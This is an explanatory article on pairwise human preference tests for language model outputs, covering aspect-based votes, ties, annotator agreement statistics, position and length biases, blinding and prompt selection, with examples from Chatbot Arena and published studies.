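# Pairwise human preference tests for language model outputs: rating by aspect, allowing ties and handling differences between annotators

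## What a pairwise preference test is and what it measures

In a pairwise preference test, people compare two language models or chatbots by reading a response from each to the same prompt and saying which is better. They usually don't know which system wrote which response. They may judge the responses as a whole or on one named quality at a time, such as coherence or truthfulness. The results over many prompts give an estimate of how often people prefer one system to the other.

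The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927, and teachers have since used paired comparison to mark pupils' writing. Chatbots led to much larger tests. In April 2023, researchers at UC Berkeley opened Chatbot Arena, a website where any visitor can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous systems and vote before seeing their names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024. In 2026 the site, now called Arena, reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month. Technology companies run smaller tests with hired professionals, and tests in academic papers are smaller still, often with a hundred prompts and three judges.

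The two responses to one prompt form a pair. An annotator is anyone who judges pairs, paid or unpaid, and a vote is one annotator's answer to one question about one pair. A vote is decisive if the annotator picks one response, and a tie if the annotator judges that neither is better. Some tests, including Arena's, also offer a both-bad vote for pairs in which neither response is acceptable. Others are forced choices, which means they don't allow ties. An aspect is a quality that annotators judge separately, and an overall preference is a vote on which response is better, all things considered.

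### A specimen from 2021

*CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021) reports a test small enough to describe in full. CEM, the Commonsense-aware Empathetic Chatting Machine, was a dialogue system designed to reply with empathy to someone describing an experience. It was trained on a single graphics card, and its replies averaged under ten words. The system is outdated by current standards, but papers still copy its evaluation.

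The conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 exchanges between crowdworkers in which a speaker describes something that happened and a listener responds. Each system had to write the listener's next line. The paper compared CEM with three earlier systems, including MoEL, which combines the outputs of separate components for each emotion, and MIME, which mirrors the speaker's emotion to a degree. One of the paper's examples would probably be an easy choice for most annotators. A speaker has felt ready for a puppy for some months and has let people know. CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" MoEL replied, "That is good, I am glad you did not get a dog."

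For the test proper, the authors drew 100 pairs at random and gave each pair to three crowdworkers, who answered three questions about it:

- Coherence: which response is more coherent in content and relevant to the context?
- Empathy: which shows more understanding of the user's situation and a more appropriate emotion?
- Informativeness: which conveys more information about the context?

The authors allowed ties but encouraged annotators to pick a side. Two of the three comparisons came out as follows.

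| Comparison | Aspect | Win (%) | Lose (%) | Ties (%), by subtraction | Fleiss' kappa | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM vs. MoEL | Coherence | 53.6 | 37.6 | 9 | 0.57 | p < 0.05 |
| CEM vs. MoEL | Empathy | 52.0 | 38.0 | 10 | 0.57 | p < 0.05 |
| CEM vs. MoEL | Informativeness | 61.0 | 30.6 | 8 | 0.51 | p < 0.05 |
| CEM vs. MIME | Coherence | 52.0 | 42.3 | 6 | 0.44 | p < 0.05 |
| CEM vs. MIME | Empathy | 50.3 | 41.6 | 8 | 0.57 | p < 0.05 |
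| CEM vs. MIME | Informativeness | 48.6 | 45.0 | 6 | 0.51 | p ≥ 0.1 |

"Win" is the share of all votes that went to CEM's response, and "Lose" is the share that went to the other system's. The paper's table omits ties, but their share can be found by subtracting the other two from 100%. The percentages match whole numbers of votes out of 300, truncated to one decimal place, so each row covers 100 pairs with three votes each. Kappa measures how much the three annotators agreed, and the last column shows the result of testing whether wins outnumber losses by more than chance would explain.

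Sabour and colleagues chose this design because they distrusted the two tasks that earlier papers had used. In one, crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance and empathy. Sabour and colleagues objected that people apply such a scale by different criteria and so agree poorly. In the other, crowdworkers picked the better of two responses with no guidance, and Sabour and colleagues worried that each person might decide on qualities that the study was not about. Whether this second objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who claims to have built a more empathetic system needs votes about empathy, but a company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will like has good reason to let them use their own criteria.

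Annotators asked to judge one aspect may still judge another. CEM did not clearly beat MIME on informativeness, and the paper suggests that some annotators may have mistaken longer replies for more informative ones, since MIME's replies averaged 12.8 words and CEM's 9.6. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the paper reports no similar inquiry into the comparisons that CEM won.

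Recent papers keep the same basic design but change the details. *ES4R* (2026), on empathetic replies to speech, follows the 2021 design with 100 conversations, but uses five aspects and replaces the crowdworkers with three specialists in emotional dialogue. *EmoStance* (2026) collected 800 votes from 20 annotators, who could choose "both bad" as well as a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) used CEM itself as the baseline.

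### From votes to numbers

The first row of the table, coherence against MoEL, corresponds to 161 wins, 113 losses and 26 ties out of 300 votes. Researchers summarize votes like these in several ways, and the resulting figures look quite different.

The win rate is the share of votes a system wins, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. CEM's win rate is 161/300, or 53.7%, if ties are included in the total, and 161/274, or 58.8%, if they are excluded. The preference margin is the distance between the win rate without ties and 50%, which here is 8.8 percentage points. Net preference is wins minus losses, divided by all votes including ties, which here is (161 − 113)/300, or 16%. Net preference runs from −100% to 100%, while the margin can't exceed 50 points, so a reader who confuses the two will be off by a factor of about two.

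All of these figures would shift if someone repeated the test with new pairs and new annotators. The standard error is the typical size of that shift. For a share *p* among *n* independent votes, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3 percentage points for 58.8% of 274 votes. As a rule of thumb, the long-run figure lies within two standard errors of the observed one about 95 times in 100. But the formula assumes that the votes are independent, and three votes on the same pair tend to be similar. The true standard error in the 2021 test was therefore probably larger, which also makes the paper's significance marks questionable.

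A p-value is another way to describe this uncertainty. It is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if people had no preference between the systems. Suppose ten annotators vote and eight choose system A. If each had tossed a coin, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 8–2, in either direction, would be 112/1,024. The p-value is therefore 0.11, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This calculation is a sign test, the one in the table's last column. It leaves out ties and tests whether the wins and losses are consistent with coin tosses. A p-value is not the probability that the two systems are equally good, and a small p-value does not mean that the difference is large.

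An agreement coefficient describes the annotators themselves. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people voting at random would often coincide, so the coefficient takes chance out:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs without ties and agree on 76. If each chose system A half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 pairs by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), and the coefficient is (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.52. If each chose A on 80 pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the coefficient falls to (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

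Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, is similar and can also handle missing votes. The 2021 paper labels values between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". In the coherence row, kappa was 0.57. If ties counted as a third kind of answer, chance agreement in that row was about 44%, which means that any two annotators comparing the same pair of short replies gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

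### Why compare instead of score

Scoring responses separately shows how good each one is as well as which is better, but annotators use the scale differently. One may give a 4 to a response that another would give a 3, and a single annotator's standard may drift during a session. In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges both responses at the same time and by the same standard. Chiang and colleagues built Chatbot Arena on votes because they could not hope to set a consistent grading rubric for so many users.

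In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into orderings to compare error rates. When people judged distances between cities, the orderings derived from scores were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. Comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks and also took less time, partly because pairing the items reduced the number of answers needed. Evidently, people do not compare two things by mentally scoring each one and subtracting.

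The gain was smallest, though, for judging advertising taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's reply. The error rate was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores, where "error" meant disagreement between people, since taglines have no right answer. Each comparison also has only two possible answers, so a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more information. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, comparisons give better estimates only if their errors are rare enough to make up for this. The paper recommends trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

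In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, once by rating them on a 1–5 scale and once by comparing them in pairs. The specialists agreed more when comparing, with a Kendall's W (a measure from 0 to 1 of how alike several people's rankings are) of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when both formats had the same number of judgements. The study used paintings, so the result may not carry over to text.

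The closest study of text is *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators judged English translations of Chinese news passages and German translations of English ones in three settings. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error by type and severity. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations side by side and said only whether one was better, one was much better, or the two were about the same. The same three people judged each document in all three settings, so differences between people cannot explain differences between settings. To measure agreement, the researchers reduced every judgement to a win, a loss or a tie.

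| Setting | Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, errors marked | 0.218 | 0.235 | baseline |
| Side by side, errors marked | 0.251 | 0.359 | about 20% more |
| Side by side, better one chosen | 0.238 | 0.240 | about 60% less |

Agreement was higher in both side-by-side settings than in the single one, and Song and colleagues conclude that comparing improves agreement. The choice-only setting, in the bottom row, most resembles a preference test, but its advantage was only 0.02 for one language pair and less than 0.01 for the other. The sizeable gain, for German, came when translators compared translations and also had to mark the errors. They suspect that a bare choice forces people to weigh accuracy against style, and that people weigh them differently. In the choice-only setting, agreement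 was highest on the shortest passages, so it may be lower for chatbot answers that run to several screens.

The stronger argument for the plain choice in this study is that it took less than half the time of full error marking and put the systems in nearly the same order. All five Chinese–English comparisons came out the same way in every setting. Only one English–German comparison flipped, between two systems whose difference in the choice-only setting was well within chance. One weakness of the study is that the one-at-a-time judgements dated from 2023, when the task had been shaped to suit other researchers' purposes, while the side-by-side ones dated from 2024.

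A test can combine comparison with scoring. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators several translations on one screen and asked them to score each from 0 to 100. With three on screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores narrowed from 20 points to 17. Annotators were no more consistent with themselves when they saw the same translation twice. Still, this looks like a sensible compromise when a study needs to know how good the responses are as well as which is better.

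### What a preference does not establish

Pairwise comparisons do not seem to be simply a less noisy version of scores, because the two formats often give different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected 1–7 ratings and pairwise choices on the same language model responses. Across 500 comparisons by humans, the two formats gave different answers 58% of the time. This figure overstates the difference between the formats, because it includes every case in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and because people disagreed a good deal even within one format. A fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for near misses involving a tie.

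The feedback format can change the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues built two variants of one system, one tuned with comparison data and the other with ratings. When humans compared responses, the comparison-tuned variant led the untuned system by 11.2% and the ratings-tuned variant led it by 5.3%. When humans rated responses, the leads were 4% and 5%. Bansal and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to annotators paying attention to different qualities, since they tended to reward dense responses when rating and accurate ones when comparing. So a preference test measures which response people choose when they see two side by side, and someone who sees only one, as nearly every chatbot user does, may value other things in it.

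A preference is also relative. CEM's wins over MoEL show that annotators preferred its replies to some rather poor ones, and a system can win every vote in a test without producing one response that anybody would want. Preferences among one set of systems also have no fixed units. Zhao and colleagues needed ratings on which their experts agreed to put the preference results on a scale that meant the same thing for landscapes as for portraits.

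Preference is also separate from correctness. Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether they rest on human preference or on ground truth (answers known to be right), and they put Chatbot Arena in the preference group. An annotator who cannot check a claim will vote on how believable it sounds. A test can include truthfulness as an aspect, but the votes then record which response *seemed* more truthful to those annotators, and their value depends on what the annotators knew and whether they looked anything up. For matters of taste or tact, there may be no right answer. *EmoStance* treats its votes as evidence of preference only, because different annotators can reasonably favour different replies to the same person.

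The same caution applies to public rankings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on Arena's table for 16–22 November, notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Neon third with 1,513. On the standard Elo scale, a 14-point gap means the higher-rated system should win about 52% of votes that are not ties, an advantage few individual users would notice.

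Pairwise preference tests don't measure how useful a response proves over time. Annotators vote within minutes of reading, before anyone has run the code for a month, handed in the essay or followed the advice. A response that pleases at once keeps its vote even if it turns out to be useless a week later. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up with the same people and ask how the answer worked out.

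## Preparing the pairs: prompts, conversations, blinding and order

Before annotators vote, the people running the test choose prompts, collect responses from both systems and decide how to present them. Each step can change the win rate by several points, which may be more than the real difference between the systems.

### Choosing the prompts

A win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on the mix of topics. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open system, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an automated judge instead of human voters. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. A test with equal numbers of prompts from these two topics would give GPT-4 a win rate of 75%, while one with nine film prompts for every programming prompt would give it 58%.

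Most academic tests use a fixed set of prompts. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a collection of human votes in seven languages, took 100 of their English prompts from an existing benchmark and added 25 news articles to summarize. With a fixed set, other researchers can repeat the test, and several annotators can judge each pair, so their agreement can be measured. But the result applies only to prompts like those in the set. Mikhailov and colleagues favoured prompts that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which is practical but leaves out specialist work. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later systems.

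On Chatbot Arena, where the voters write the prompts, the mix is much broader. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with about 1% of the total. Arena reports that around 70% of prompts each month are new, so developers can't prepare for most of them. The voter also knows what the prompt was for, which an outside annotator has to guess. But each pair normally gets a single vote, so nobody can tell whether a second person would have agreed. The voters also decide which topics the test covers, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Popular prompts recur often, and according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has limited how many votes it keeps on the most repeated ones since July 2025, which removes about 10% of all votes.

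A company that wants to know which system its customers will prefer should sample prompts from what they actually ask. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that does something similar, in which people using Scale AI's chat application occasionally get two replies and choose between them. Only 12% of their prompts were about coding and 4% about reasoning, and most required no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. On this mix, versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering did not rank above those that answered directly. The reasoning versions did better on hard prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the overall result. The ranking could easily mislead a law firm choosing a system for legal research.

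Reporting results separately for each type of prompt avoids much of this trouble if each type has enough votes. Arena does this with a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of its total. A smaller test can set a quota for each type in advance. It should also decide in advance which prompts to exclude, because someone who has already read the responses may find reasons to drop the prompts on which a favoured system did badly.

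### Single replies or whole conversations

Some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, only become visible over several turns. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether results differ when annotators vote after each turn or after the whole dialogue. The study compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: one with only 90 million parameters, one without the final training on dialogue, and the same system without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

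In the per-turn test, a crowdworker chatted while playing a character. After each message, the crowdworker saw a reply from each of the two systems, in random order, chose one and gave a reason. The conversation continued from the chosen reply until each side had spoken six times. In the whole-dialogue test, crowdworkers read two finished conversations, each between a person and one system, and said which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won on this preference question.

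| Difference between the systems | Per turn, share of all votes | Per turn, share of conversations won | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on dialogue | 80% | 93% | 70% |
| Number of parameters | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| Minimum reply length | 63% | 74% | 77% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that per-turn votes are better at exposing replies that make no sense in context, while whole-dialogue votes are better at detecting subtle differences and patterns such as length. They suggest that nonsense is obvious to someone in the middle of a chat but easy to skim over in a transcript.

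The main comparison uses the share of conversations won, which exaggerates the advantage of per-turn voting. A system wins a conversation if it wins most of the turns after the first, so one with a 65% chance of winning each of five turns wins 76% of conversations. When individual votes are counted instead, the advantage of per-turn voting for the dialogue-trained system falls from 23 points to 10. The 8-point gap for the number of parameters could be chance, since each figure is based on only a few hundred votes. The per-turn figures also include the first reply. Every chat opened with "Hi!", and the larger BlenderBot did very badly on that turn, apparently because it was less likely to say hello back.

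The per-turn method also hides how a system's mistakes would have affected the rest of the conversation, because the chat always continues from the preferred reply, which may come from the other system. Votes on whole dialogues reflect these effects, but annotators may not weigh all turns equally. When Smith and colleagues had people rate each reply during a chat and then the whole conversation, ratings of later replies were more closely related to the final score than ratings of earlier ones.

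BlenderBot is long obsolete, and larger platforms have since chosen a format without testing it against the alternative. Arena lets users keep chatting until they can pick a winner, but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, so most votes were about single replies. Scale AI places its comparisons inside conversations already under way, and Arena began doing the same with 10% of its ordinary chats in March 2026. Arena found that systems did better when the earlier turns came from a system made by the same company. This suggests a mid-conversation vote depends partly on which system wrote the earlier turns, perhaps because users have grown used to its style or because a system continues more smoothly from text like its own. The earlier turns should therefore favour neither system, or each system should supply them equally often.

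If both systems hold a full conversation, the researcher has to decide whether to send them the same messages. HUMAINE, a study of how preferences vary between demographic groups, sends each participant's messages to both. This keeps the two conversations comparable, but the messages may suit one better than the other. If one system asks the user's budget and the other recommends a laptop straight away, the reply "about $800" makes sense only in the first conversation. Writing separate messages for each system is more natural, but one system may then win because its conversation happened to take a more interesting turn, so the researcher needs more conversations to average out that luck. For most purposes, single replies plus a smaller set of full conversations would be a sensible way to divide the budget.

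### Generating the responses

A test compares systems with particular settings, and changing a setting can change the winner. Smith and colleagues compared one system with and without a constraint on reply length, and the constrained version won 77% of the whole-dialogue votes. Scale AI used each system's raw output, without asking for any particular formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often left out Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists, and they tended to rank lower. A company deploying either one would probably have added an instruction to use Markdown.

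A developer can also submit a version that the public never gets. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick system on Chatbot Arena. Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers who want a score published before release to confirm in writing that the system is identical to the one they will release. Many names in Arena's rankings now include the reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5, for example, has separate entries for "high" and "max". Any report of a preference test should give the exact version, the date, the instructions to the system, the reasoning effort, the length limit and any tools the system could use.

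Most systems also give a different answer each time, because they choose words partly at random. Tests usually keep one response per system per prompt, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, and this adds a kind of noise that more annotators can't reduce. Suppose system A gives a good answer 70% of the time on every prompt, and system B always gives a mediocre one. Annotators always prefer a good answer to a mediocre one and a mediocre answer to a bad one, so A's true win rate is 70%. A researcher with 300 votes to spend could use them in two ways:

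- With 100 prompts, one response each and three annotators per pair, the three annotators always agree. The 300 votes contain only 100 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points.
- With 100 prompts, three fresh responses each and one annotator per pair, there are 300 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/300), or 2.6 points.

Real annotators disagree, so the gain would be smaller. The plan with fresh responses also provides no measure of agreement unless several people rate some of the pairs. If new prompts are easy to find, 300 prompts with one response each would be better still, because they would also average out differences between prompts. Extra responses are most useful when prompts are scarce, such as when experts had to write them. The researcher should keep every response and not regenerate disappointing ones, unless the product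 would do the same.

### Hiding which system is which

Annotators who know which company made a response may vote for the company rather than the response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while names are visible don't affect the rankings. Once a vote has revealed the names, new systems replace the old ones, so users can't apply what they have just learned. Users can still ask a system what it is called. Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained names such as GPT or Claude. Since July 2025, Arena has also used an automated classifier to find prompts that try to expose a system's identity, and these account for less than 4% of votes. In a test with prepared responses, researchers can search the text for names before voting starts.

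A response's style can also reveal which system wrote it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognize its headings, its emoji or the way it opens an answer. Removing these features would change what the annotators are supposed to judge, so it is usually better to keep them and display both responses in the same font and layout. Researchers can then check whether the blinding worked by asking annotators afterwards to guess which system wrote which response. If about half of the guesses are right, knowledge of the systems' identities probably had little influence. If many more are right, the researchers can check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently.

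Blinding is hardest in the middle of a chat, because the user has just read several replies from one of the two systems. Scale AI hides the systems' names and adds a term to its statistical model for any advantage the familiar system might have.

Response speed is another clue that can influence raters. Scale AI's application displays both replies as the systems produce them, and users tended to prefer the slower one. The company suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but slower systems may also be better in ways that its analysis missed. The simplest precaution is to generate all responses beforehand and show both replies in a pair at the same time. A team choosing a system for live customer service might prefer to keep the real delays, since its customers will experience them.

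### Which response goes on the left

Annotators may favour one side of the screen whatever appears there. Suppose two systems are equally good, and annotators choose the left response 55% of the time. A system that always appears on the left will win 55% of the votes. With 1,000 votes, that lead is about three standard errors, so the difference would be statistically significant even though the systems are equally good. If the software picks the sides at random for each pair, the same system wins 55% of votes when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right, so it averages 50%.

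Assigning sides at random doesn't guarantee an even split. A system shown on the left in 58 of 100 pairs would win 50.8% in this example. Researchers can easily remove this small error by giving each system the left side in exactly half of the pairs and shuffling the list.

Ordinary votes are enough to estimate position bias if the software records which side each output appeared on. Suppose system A wins 62% of decisive votes when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. Half the difference, 5 points, is the estimated bias towards the left, and the average, 57%, is A's win rate with the bias removed. With 500 decisive votes in each position, the standard error of the bias is about 1.6 points. With 150 in each, it is nearly 3 points, so a small test may not detect a bias of this size. Showing each system equally often on each side still keeps the bias from favouring either one.

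A quicker measure is the share of votes that go to the left response, which *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) uses for automated judges. An unbiased judge that is given every pair in both orders should have a share of 50%. If the orders aren't balanced, the share can also reflect differences in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human votes, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 points. The paper suggests that people may have been more impressed by what they read last, but also that stronger systems may have written more of the second responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, response A won 58–64% of decisive votes on every aspect except safety, which could also be due to position or to an uneven assignment of systems to the A slot.

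Showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped can show whether annotators prefer one side. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, did this with 10% of its pairs and found that human annotators gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time on average. This limits how large the bias can be, because an annotator who picks the same response both times has chosen each side once. If 10% of answers were inconsistent and all of them went to the left, the left side would get 55% of the votes. The actual bias was probably smaller, since some of the inconsistency must have been carelessness.

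Inconsistency by itself does not prove a bias. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs in both orders and calculated the proportion of biased choices for each person. But someone who guessed every time would choose the same side twice on about half of the pairs without favouring either side, so it is important to count the two sides separately. Suppose annotators see 200 pairs in both orders and choose as follows:

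| Choices across the two orders | Pairs | Votes for left | Votes for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response both times | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| Left both times | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Right both times | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 220 | 180 |

The left side gets 220 of 400 votes, or 55%, which is a bias of 5 points. If the inconsistent pairs had split 14 to 14, the annotators would have been just as inconsistent but not biased.

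These measurements suggest that position affects people less than it affects automated judges, for which *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites effects of 25% to 75%. However, the setting can matter. In May 2026, Arena reported that users favoured the left response in comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, and it changed its ranking formula to compensate. People whose chat has been interrupted may click the first acceptable reply.

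### Length and formatting

Annotators tend to prefer longer responses. In Scale AI's data, the left response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Researchers disagree about whether to treat this preference as a bias to remove or as part of what people want.

Chatbot Arena is the best-known case. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The site ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. They added a term for style:

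P(left wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two responses, and γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both responses. A 40-token response against a 20-token one gives *z* = 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. If γ were 1 and the systems were equally strong, the longer response would win 58% of the time in the first case and 50.5% in the second. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. Fitting the model to the votes estimates every β and γ together, and the βs then rank the systems as if all responses had the same style.

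Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Scale AI makes a similar adjustment that also covers loading time, which moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

People who see length as a confound can point to evidence that voters overlook substance. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed about 5,200 Arena votes, using GPT-4-Turbo to rate the responses on 29 properties. When two responses were otherwise equal, the one with fewer minor errors had a 49% chance of winning, so minor errors made no difference. Having fewer severe errors raised the chance to 63%. Length was among the three properties voters rewarded most in requests for advice and in general chat. In *Style Over Substance*,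 Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers and experts to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that style could count for more than factual accuracy.

The argument against adjusting for length is that longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem. If a system explains its reasoning, its answer becomes both longer and better, and the formula may attribute some of the effect of quality to length. They call their analysis observational because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Smith and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing only the minimum length, and the version with longer replies won clearly. But the crowdworkers often gave reasons that included words such as "information" and "detailed", so they may have been rewarding content rather than length.

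*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 decisive votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. The statistical model included length, citations and unique content, meaning how much of a response's content was missing from the other response. An increase of one standard deviation in length lowered the chance of winning by 1.2 points, which was not significant, while the same increase in unique content raised it by 4.2 points. Voters also preferred fewer citations, but from a wider range of sources. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every group of annotators rewards length, or to reuse one test's adjustment in another.

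Arena's adjustments vary by leaderboard. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Arena, then called LMArena, tried adding each response's emoji count and emotional tone to the adjustment. That August it turned style adjustment off by default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there. It still adjusts for style elsewhere, and since May 2026 the formula for several leaderboards has included terms for the left-side bias and the same-company advantage in ordinary chats. Correcting for position is much less controversial than correcting for length, because the side an answer appears on is not a reason to prefer it.

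For most tests, the unadjusted win rate should be the main result, because real users will get the responses at their real length. An adjusted win rate estimates something narrower, which system people would prefer if both wrote in the same style, and is useful for checking whether a lead depends on verbosity. Researchers can also estimate that preference by instructing both systems to write about 200 words in part of the test. This method doesn't depend on a statistical model, but some systems will follow the limit more closely than others, so researchers still have to check the word counts.

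## Choosing the aspects and wording the questions

Asking annotators to compare outputs on individual aspects can help explain their overall preference and reveal weaknesses that the overall preference doesn't show. But these questions take time, and annotators find it hard to judge one quality without being swayed by the others.

### What aspect votes add and what they cost

One prompt in *PRIMEAPE*, the collection of votes in seven languages, is a question about the actor Chris Tucker's first film. The first response was *House Party 3*. The second was *Friday*, followed by a statement that Tucker's debut was actually *Panther*. The annotator rated the two equal on relevance, naturalness and safety, but preferred the first on truthfulness and overall. The overall vote alone would not have shown whether the second response lost because it was wrong or because it contradicted itself.

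Aspect votes can also distinguish systems that suit different uses. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, which ranked 28 systems overall and on four aspects. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. That difference matters to a company that wants a system for data analysis and cares little about communication style.

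Most of the cost is annotators' time. Mikhailov and colleagues paid about $25 an hour, and each pair took 12 minutes on average, so five votes on a pair, with written reasons, cost about $5.

More detailed criteria do not guarantee better judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated responses to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses, prompted for three levels of quality. The lawyers compared some responses as wholes and scored others by points on a detailed list of criteria. The response prompted for higher quality won 67% of the overall comparisons but had the higher point total only 54% of the time, and the comparisons took less than half as long as the scoring. The study does not cleanly test splitting quality into aspects, because the lawyers applied the list to one response at a time. It is still a good reason to keep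 the overall question even when the aspects seem to cover everything.

### Where the aspects come from

Some tests start from a theory of what a good response is. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. It required responses to be accurate, to separate scholarly consensus from minority opinion, and to avoid inflammatory language, among other things. Three senior scholars who had helped to develop the framework then compared systems on 150 prompts, but each vote covered all of these principles at once. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.142. The scholars may have disagreed about facts, the treatment of minority opinions or tone, but we can't tell which from their votes. A framework like this already provides a list of possible aspects, and separate votes on two or three of them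 would have helped to locate the disagreement.

Another approach is to start from the errors that cause trouble in use. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began with the reasons that crowdworkers and experts had given for their ratings in an earlier study. They dropped the most subjective ones, such as ease of understanding, and added problems that bother users of real products, such as refusals of reasonable requests. Watching people work can also reveal aspects that a theory might miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the researchers who tested a system for answering questions about academic papers preferred it to admit that it lacked the information rather than attempt an unreliable answer. Other users may want the opposite, since Li and colleagues, in their analysis of Arena votes, found that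 admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties in requests for advice, knowledge questions and creative writing. Reports of errors should therefore be collected from people like the system's intended users.

The third approach is to collect many ratings in a pilot and see which ones people distinguish. Petrova and colleagues asked 514 Americans to do six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, each with a different system, and to rate their experience on 30 scales. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality. They had expected five qualities, but the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning and understanding" was 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1, which suggests that the two couldn't be separated using these ratings. They settled on four: task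 performance and reasoning; the flow of the interaction; communication style; and trust, ethics and safety.

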